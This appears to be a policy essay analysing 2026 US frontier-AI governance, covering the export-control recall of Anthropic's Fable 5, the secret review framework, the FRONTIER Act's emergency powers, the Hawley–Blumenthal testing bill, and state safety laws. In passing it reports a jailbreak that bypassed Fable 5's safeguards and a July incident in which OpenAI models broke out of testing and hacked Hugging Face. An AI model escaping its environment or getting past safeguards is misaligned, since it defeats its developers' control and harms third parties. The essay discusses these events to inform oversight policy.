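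The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Anthropic describes some of this as a continuation of earlier work, and much of it may be worthwhile. But no statute required these commitments, and Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse them while its best models were off the market.

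### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department used an "is informed" notice, which lets it require a single company, by confidential letter, to get a license for a particular export. The letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a fixed set of countries and a statutory provision for interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first citation odd, because the regulation concerns countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered nearly all foreigners.

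Anthropic may not be exporting anything when a foreigner uses its model. Under the export regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The export-control bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

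The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Engineers can similarly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code, with difficulty, from the object code that computers run, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code as an export of this kind. The Harvard essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems fair. The department would have had a stronger legal case if it had restricted the transfer of the weights themselves.

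Members of Congress also asked, in a letter of 18 June, whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. If he is right, one department can remove a model from the world market without consulting any other.

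The courts had little time to settle any of this. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. The Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes the regulations, also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a challenger mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution.

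### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and said publicly that the limited preview was at the government's request. The preview started on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

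The general release followed on 9 July, after a delay of just under two weeks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, which a White House official disputed. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, because companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The government hadn't issued an order, so OpenAI had nothing to appeal.

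A week later, CNBC's sources said the administration had also begun deciding which organizations could use new frontier models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The White House again denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the beginning of August and discussed it with leading AI companies on 4 August. They told the companies that they wouldn't publish it, although they planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor. Some in the industry worried that firms that weren't at the meeting wouldn't join a review they knew little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who could become a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments would qualify.

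Some of the framework's content leaked. It applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models from US companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). It would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. The exemption may help American companies compete with cheap Chinese models, but it's hard to defend on safety grounds because nobody can recall published weights.

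The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) objects that the government is applying the framework in secret and under unknown legal authority. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

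### The argument over de facto licensing

In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the national security law site Lawfare. Conner had already made the argument at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner argues that the administration's steps together let it set standards for new models, choose their first users and decide when the public gets them, though no single step created the system. Companies cooperate because they fear what will happen if they refuse. Less than two weeks before OpenAI received its request, the government had shut down a competitor's models.

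The center is a left-leaning think tank, but some on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor the framework was a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeats an argument its author made when Trump signed the order, that the order really established involuntary pre-approval, and takes the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Industry executives also told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised safety concerns.

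The White House says participation is voluntary, and legally it has a point. A developer that declines the government's tests breaks no rule in the June order, whereas a licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and raises the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. Also, the action against Anthropic was a recall of Fable 5, which had already launched without a license.

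Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully create a mandatory system unless Congress or an existing statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly thwart an attempt. That is probably right about a formal requirement. But a court can act only if someone sues, and a company that has agreed to a government request has little to challenge and good reasons not to annoy the officials who made it.

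"De facto licensing" reasonably describes what happened to the three leading laboratories in late June and early July. It is harder to tell whether the term still fits, because the rules are secret and much of the later evidence is about what executives fear. The term doesn't describe the situation of open-weight developers, whom the framework leaves alone.

### How the June actions compare with Anthropic's proposal

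| | Executive order, 2 June | Commerce directive, 12 June | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order; voluntary for developers | Existing export-control law | A new statute |
| Trigger | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Feared use by foreign military intelligence, after a jailbreak report | A missing or inadequate evaluation or report, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
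| Evidence | Classified government tests | Amazon's report; no details in the letter | The developer's risk assessment and an independent evaluation |
| Speed | Up to 30 days of access before partners get the model | About 90 minutes | Immediate or after a lawsuit, depending on the version |
| Published reasons | None required | None from the government | The evaluator's review, with redactions |
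| Appeal | No enforceable rights | Narrow | A court decides first, or reviews the order quickly afterwards |

Anthropic's framework, with the company's suggested limits on discretion, would probably not have allowed the directive, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. Amazon was neither the developer nor the official evaluator, and it's hard to see a significant risk of catastrophe in a technique that produced what weaker models could already do. That is the right result if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate. But if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, the agency would still have had to wait until the evaluator or Anthropic recognized the danger. A statute could fix this by requiring the evaluator to examine any credible outside report within, say, three days.

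The directive shows that the government can stop a model very quickly. It worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it could control, obeyed at once, and couldn't tell its American users from foreign ones. The last condition was accidental, and if Anthropic had checked its customers' passports, every American could have kept using Fable 5, including any who wanted to misuse it. Export controls are therefore a poor tool against a danger that could just as easily come from inside the country, such as someone in the US trying to make a pathogen.

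Acting quickly also harmed security. Partners using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks, and others waited longer. Axios noted that the loss held back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. If the government had published a test for when a jailbreak justifies a recall, it might have left Mythos 5 with its vetted users and restricted only Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Amazon had bypassed. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting such a test. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure.

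### Evidence of political misuse

Without public standards, officials can also use the power to block models quickly to favor allies or punish opponents. Conner gives the example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refuses the Democratic National Committee, and keeps both decisions secret. Nothing like this is known to have happened. But Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the Pentagon since February, and the courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

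Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

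The California decision is the best evidence that this administration has used a security power to punish an AI company, but it doesn't show that the export directive was also a punishment. The directive followed a report from another company, ended within three weeks after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, and came shortly before the government held back an OpenAI model, though OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. Even Conner accepts that the directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

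The appeals court's decision may matter more for a future blocking power. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every company that trains and updates its models has that ability, so the same reasoning could support action against any of them. If Congress required specific test results before the government could block a model, the government would have to show a court what the model could do, rather than just that its developer could change it.

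## Rival federal designs in Congress and from OpenAI

Congress could decide by law who may block a model and on what evidence. The most detailed attempt comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, in June 2026, did not let any official block a model for being dangerous, but the bill they introduced seven weeks later would let the commerce secretary suspend one immediately. A 2025 Senate bill would require developers to take part in government testing before releasing a model. OpenAI has proposed a mandatory test but no power to block models.

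### The June discussion draft

Obernolte and Trahan published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft on 4 June, six days before Amodei's essay. It runs to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and most of them cover subjects other than frontier models, such as the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The rules for frontier models apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. The FLOP count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, while Anthropic's framework leaves open whether such training counts.

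Every covered company would have to publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model, and report safety incidents within 15 days. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an "independent verification organization" to check their work twice a year. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

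These verifiers would have better access than the evaluators in Anthropic's framework, who are entitled only to "reasonable responses" to their questions. A developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, as far as the verifier's work reasonably requires. CAISI would license verifiers after deciding whether the tests and methods each applicant proposed were good enough. This design is closer than Amodei's own version to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. It also shares their main weakness, because each developer picks its verifier.

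The draft protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone who died, proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, careful organizations might refuse work that could bankrupt them. But with this immunity, the main penalty for a lax verifier is losing its license.

Verifiers would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people, an expected loss of a thousand lives. If the model also seems likely to save two thousand lives by speeding up medical research, its safeguards would count as acceptable, even if a better filter could halve the risk at little cost.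 Forecasts of a model's benefits are likely to come mostly from the company that wants to sell it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times the center's 2026 appropriation and somewhat more than IFP's estimate of the cost of all its assigned tasks. CAISI could also have paid its technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which would have helped it recruit them. But an authorization only permits Congress to spend the money, and Congress often appropriates less.

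CAISI could not have stopped a model. A verifier who concluded that a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have had up to seven days to tell the attorney general, who could then sue for fines and for an injunction to make the developer comply. That might occasionally keep a model off the market, if the company's safety framework promised not to deploy models above a certain level of danger and a court enforced the promise. But the company would write that promise itself, subject to any rules the Commerce Department made. It could also ignore the verifier's recommendations, since it only had to describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any".

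The draft also had a gap on cyberattacks, the area that worried Washington most. Its definition of catastrophic risk included help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but counted a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped a human hacker exploit thousands of vulnerabilities would mostly have fallen outside the definition. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only two months earlier.

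In return for the federal rules, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of any AI model for three years. "Development" covered everything up to deployment, including the decision whether a model was safe enough to deploy. States could still have regulated what happened after deployment. The federal rules on safety frameworks and audits would have expired after the same three years, so Congress would have had to renew both the rules and the limit on states, or let states regulate development again.

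DLA Piper notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) pointed to another obstacle, the White House's skepticism of strict requirements on companies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House because some in the industry and various members of Congress opposed it.

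### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It keeps only the draft's provisions on frontier models, leaving out those on whistleblower protections and CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers. The bill funds this office only through developers' registration fees.

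| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP; officials may raise it but not lower it |
| Who must hire a verifier | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Safety frameworks | Commerce may set standards | Commerce must set minimum requirements within 180 days |
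| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier tells attorneys general within seven days | Verifier tells the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary may suspend the model |
| State laws | No state rules on AI development for three years | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports; no end date |

The new bill sorts developers into three groups by size. Any company above the compute threshold must publish reports on its models and disclose incidents. A company that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Only the very largest need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

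This treats midsized challengers better than Anthropic's framework does. A developer with $600 million a year in AI revenue would avoid the most demanding review. However, a company moves up a group only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion on its models and sold nothing would need no safety framework, audit or verifier. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory because a company has to meet only one of its two financial tests.

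The compute threshold is a bigger problem because, by Kaplan's figures, the bill would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. The under secretary is supposed to consider efficiency improvements when reviewing the threshold. Those improvements are a reason to lower it, but the bill only lets the under secretary raise it. The threshold also limits the emergency power, because the secretary can suspend only models above it and models derived from one already under an order.

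The bill's definitions of dangerous events are better than they were in June. Helping someone develop or release a cyber weapon now counts as a catastrophic risk. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, whereas Anthropic's framework requires death or injury. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, this covers any model that breaks out of its testing environment. If that is right, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the July breakout in which its models hacked Hugging Face. One of the bill's sponsors, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited a breakout of this kind when she introduced it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

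One criticism in the same post is that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. This is mostly true, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of smaller hacks that together cost more than $1 billion wouldn't qualify.

The bill goes further than the framework in covering models that companies use only internally. Every three months, the larger developers would send the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and verifiers would also have to assess those risks. These requirements address Helen Toner's complaint that barriers to release would miss many of the most worrying dangers.

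### The commerce secretary's emergency power

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including by blocking a release or stopping a training run. The secretary could act on the government's own evidence, without waiting for a verifier or the developer to admit the danger. This would close the largest gap in the limited-discretion version of Anthropic's framework.

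An order would normally go through two stages, provisional and final. The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there isn't time. The developer can ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the restriction in place longer, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. Final orders last 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

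The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so only the risk has to be near, and the harm can be a long way off. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the secretary could argue that a foreseeable and material risk of mass death exists as soon as the model is available, even if nobody could finish a weapon for months. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but the bill's definition favors the secretary.

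The standard for emergency orders also leaves out a model's benefits, which are central to the verifier's test. A verifier could approve a model's safeguards after concluding that its medical benefits outweigh a small risk of catastrophe, and the secretary could still suspend the model because the risk was material. Developers would reasonably want to know which standard to meet.

No court could review the evidence for a provisional order before the final order, although a developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. The first hearing would be at the Commerce Department, before the secretary or an official the secretary chose. The department would have to show "adequate evidence", a term the bill doesn't define. For a company with Anthropic's August revenue, a 45-day suspension of a model that brought in half its sales could cost about $4 billion before any judge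 considered whether the danger was real. The federal district court in Washington could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

If courts treat AI models as speech, this procedure looks vulnerable under *Freedman v. Maryland*, because it prevents judicial review for up to 45 days and then puts the burden of suing on the developer. A narrow order against an obvious danger would probably survive as an emergency measure, but a vague order based on a disputed test might not. Congress could reduce this risk with a small change that lets a judge review the evidence within a week or two of a provisional order.

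The president could at any time fire the secretary, who holds this power. The secretary has to consult the under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement. If the bill had been law in June, the power would have belonged to Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

Some provisions protect against misuse. Each order must describe the dangerous circumstances, what would end the restriction, and what the developer could fix, if anything. Congress gets a copy within three days. The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but can keep provisional ones from the public. If the secretary has published methods for assessing a risk, the final finding must apply them. But the secretary doesn't have to publish any methods, and could avoid this requirement by not doing so.

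The secretary can tailor an order to particular users, purposes or safeguards. In June, such an order could have exempted the vetted users of Mythos 5. An order can also cover modified versions of a model and new models trained on its outputs. This is less effective for models with open weights, because the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

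Under the bill, these orders are the only way the federal government, including the president, can restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan seem to have had the June events in mind, but it's doubtful that the clause would have prevented them. Lutnick's letter gave possible use of the models by foreign military intelligence as the reason, and a future secretary could use the same wording to avoid the hearing and the deadlines. A developer could sue and argue that the real reason was catastrophic risk, but would need evidence of what officials were thinking. The clause would also do little about informal requests like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, since a company that agrees to a request is unlikely to challenge it.

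The FRONTIER Act doesn't require an outsider to examine a model before release. A developer may publish its own report on launch day, and a verifier has to report only every six months. The under secretary can order an extra assessment after a significant change in risk, and a verifier that no longer stands by an earlier favorable finding has seven days to tell the government. An attentive official could therefore get a new model tested early, but would otherwise probably learn about it when the public did.

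A rival House bill, introduced the same week by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require companies to build the technical means to slow or shut down their models, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act assumes that a developer can comply with an order, which is reasonable for models on its own servers but not for one it has lost control of.

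### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's but permanent. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the preemption's targets. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws such as consumer protection, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

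All three states' laws would predate the federal one, so a state could argue in court that its existing duties aren't "new" under the bill. The sponsors plainly intend the bill to cover those duties, and it bars states from enforcing such laws as well as from adopting them.

States might also keep some room to regulate smaller models. The preemption clause refers to any AI model, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, those above 10^26 FLOP. A state could argue that its rules for smaller models don't concern catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. If a court disagreed, a developer of an efficient but dangerous model might face neither federal nor state duties.

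It is also unclear whether a state could give itself the power to halt a dangerous model. The clause bars states from requiring approval before release, but a law that let a state attorney general ask a judge to stop a particular model doesn't clearly fall under any of the three subjects. The exclusivity clause wouldn't prevent such a law either, because it binds only the federal government.

The FRONTIER Act roughly meets Anthropic's condition that preemption stay within the subjects the federal law covers, but it is weaker than the framework, mainly because its compute threshold is higher. This weakness is more serious because the preemption has no end date, so states would remain unable to regulate those subjects even if the federal rules proved too weak. Attorneys general in states that opt in could still sue over missing reports and audits if the federal government did not, but only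 the US attorney general could bring a civil action to enforce an emergency order.

The White House wants less regulation and broader preemption. In March 2026 it sent Congress a legislative framework that would stop states from regulating AI development and leave oversight to existing agencies and industry standards, with no new federal rulemaking body. It argues that AI development crosses state lines and affects national security, so fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down without making anyone much safer. Obernolte and Trahan share the worry about conflicting state laws, which is fair, but a single national standard could be strict or lenient, so the worry doesn't support light rules in particular. Three months later, the administration itself wanted to stop a model and had to stretch export-control law to do it.

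The FRONTIER Act's supporters regard it as unfinished. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored it, called it "not perfect" and only a first step. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

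### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing program

In September 2025, nine months before Amodei's essay, senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, including source code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system, or publish it as open source, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

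The bill has no revenue test, so a nonprofit or start-up above the compute threshold would have the same duties as Google. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. This requirement protects developers from an agency that keeps expanding its reach, but it also makes it hard to lower a threshold that is already too high.

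The department would run classified tests with teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The teams would look for loss of control, deception by AI systems, threats to critical infrastructure and ways foreign adversaries might turn a system into a weapon. The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which no laboratory test is likely to measure. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions, so an ordinary software error might count.

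The program sets no standard that a model must pass before release, so it falls short of pre-release approval. It gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommends ways to contain them. Even if the report found a model extremely dangerous, the developer could release it immediately without breaking this law. The bill also doesn't clearly require the tests to be finished before release. It requires developers to "participate" in a program that will "offer" testing, and a company that had signed up and answered every request could argue that it had complied.

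Officials could still delay a release. A developer that hasn't provided the requested material is out of compliance and can't deploy, and the bill sets no deadline for the department to finish making requests. An energy secretary could hold up a model for months with repeated requests, without finding any danger or giving reasons. The bill provides no special hearing or fast appeal for this situation. This power is worse than an open power to block because it would be most useful to an official who had no good evidence.

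The fine is also a poor deterrent for the richest companies. The minimum of $1 million a day is about 0.6% of Anthropic's daily revenue in August. A court could impose more, but a company might reasonably expect the fine to stay near the minimum. A small laboratory would face the same minimum, which comes to $365 million a year.

Handing over model weights creates a security risk. The department would hold copies of some of the world's most valuable files in one place, where a single theft could expose several companies' models. It has long experience guarding nuclear secrets and would probably protect the weights better than most start-ups do. Still, testers can learn a great deal about a model through access to the developer's own servers, and the bill would be safer if it required the department to try that before obtaining the weights.

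Hawley and Blumenthal present the program as a way to gather evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill doesn't preempt state law, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their rules.

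This puts testing before the power to block models, which suits a young science. It addresses Anthropic's 2025 worry that officials would write rigid standards before they understood the risks. But much could happen in the year before the plan arrives, and Congress would then need more time to act on it.

Axios wrote in June that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. That was true of blocking at the time. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the Obernolte–Trahan draft let the government stop a model because tests had shown it to be dangerous. Six weeks later, the FRONTIER Act gave the commerce secretary a blocking power that is faster than the one in Anthropic's framework and extends to development and internal use. On testing before release, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had already gone further than the framework, which lets a developer with a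 clean record launch a model that no outsider has examined.

### OpenAI's mandatory test without a veto

OpenAI published its own design in early June, in the same week as President Trump's executive order and the Obernolte–Trahan draft. OpenAI's blueprint describes early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and raises concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and systems that act autonomously. These are close to Anthropic's four risks. The company's announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), proposes to build national rules from existing state laws, make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, and prepare the rest of government for the dangers that remain.

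OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI couldn't block them. OpenAI is therefore asking for earlier testing than Anthropic's framework does, but weaker government power. Testing by CAISI would also avoid some of the problems with private evaluators, because developers couldn't shop around for a lenient tester and government testers could use classified knowledge about weapons. But Khan points out in the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the blueprint that usable arrangements for sharing that knowledge are lacking. This matters more in OpenAI's plan than in Anthropic's, because the quality of OpenAI's proposed testing depends on CAISI.

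A test can influence a developer even if the government can't act on the result. A company that released a model after CAISI had warned it about a biological risk would struggle to defend itself in a later lawsuit. Customers and insurers might also stay away if they knew about the warning, but in June the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. If the results were secret, the decision to release a model would be left almost entirely to the developer, which would be under commercial pressure to launch.

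The lack of a veto suits OpenAI. It also reflects a reasonable doubt about whether CAISI, with its small budget and frequent changes of director, is ready to decide whether products worth billions can be released. A veto could wait until the center had more staff and a record of reliable tests, but a dangerous model may arrive before then, and Congress seldom passes a second law quickly.

Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," states agree on rules first, and Congress then turns them into national law. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, pointed to California, New York and Illinois as progress toward a common baseline. Eight days later, the FRONTIER Act proposed to override the frontier-safety laws of all three. Congress could consistently copy state rules and then displace them, and doing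 both would save money for a company that operates nationwide. But the three states rely mainly on disclosure and audits, so a federal law built from their statutes would still need another source for a power to block models.

Events soon showed how mandatory testing might work without a formal veto, as OpenAI proposed. Within weeks of publishing the blueprint, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, although no statute required it to. If CAISI had already been legally required to test the model, officials would have had the test results as well as the same informal influence over the company. They could have asked OpenAI to hold the model back without publishing a finding, meeting a standard of evidence or giving the company a hearing. OpenAI's design would not regulate such requests.

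## What California, New York and Illinois already require

Congress hasn't passed any of these bills, but three states have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. None lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have let a court do so, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor had the other rewritten.

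### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk matters outside California because New York and Illinois copied it and Anthropic recommends something similar for federal law. According to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

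- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes dangers from information that anyone can find in much the same form outside an AI model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

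Like the June House draft, the second category leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs. That is awkward for Anthropic, because such attacks are much of the danger that made it hold back Mythos Preview.

### Duties, deadlines and penalties

The three laws use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. The laws count revenue from any business, whereas Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI.

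Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller companies, the report covers little more than the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and decide whether to deploy a model. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

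Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. In California a developer can set a different reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

The other details differ more. They come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Illinois law's effective date.

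| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
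| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

All three states require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and the developer might not have to tell any of the three states. The original RAISE bill also counted the theft or escape of weights, or a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The provision on models acting on their own might have covered the OpenAI breakout that fell short of California's reporting threshold in July.

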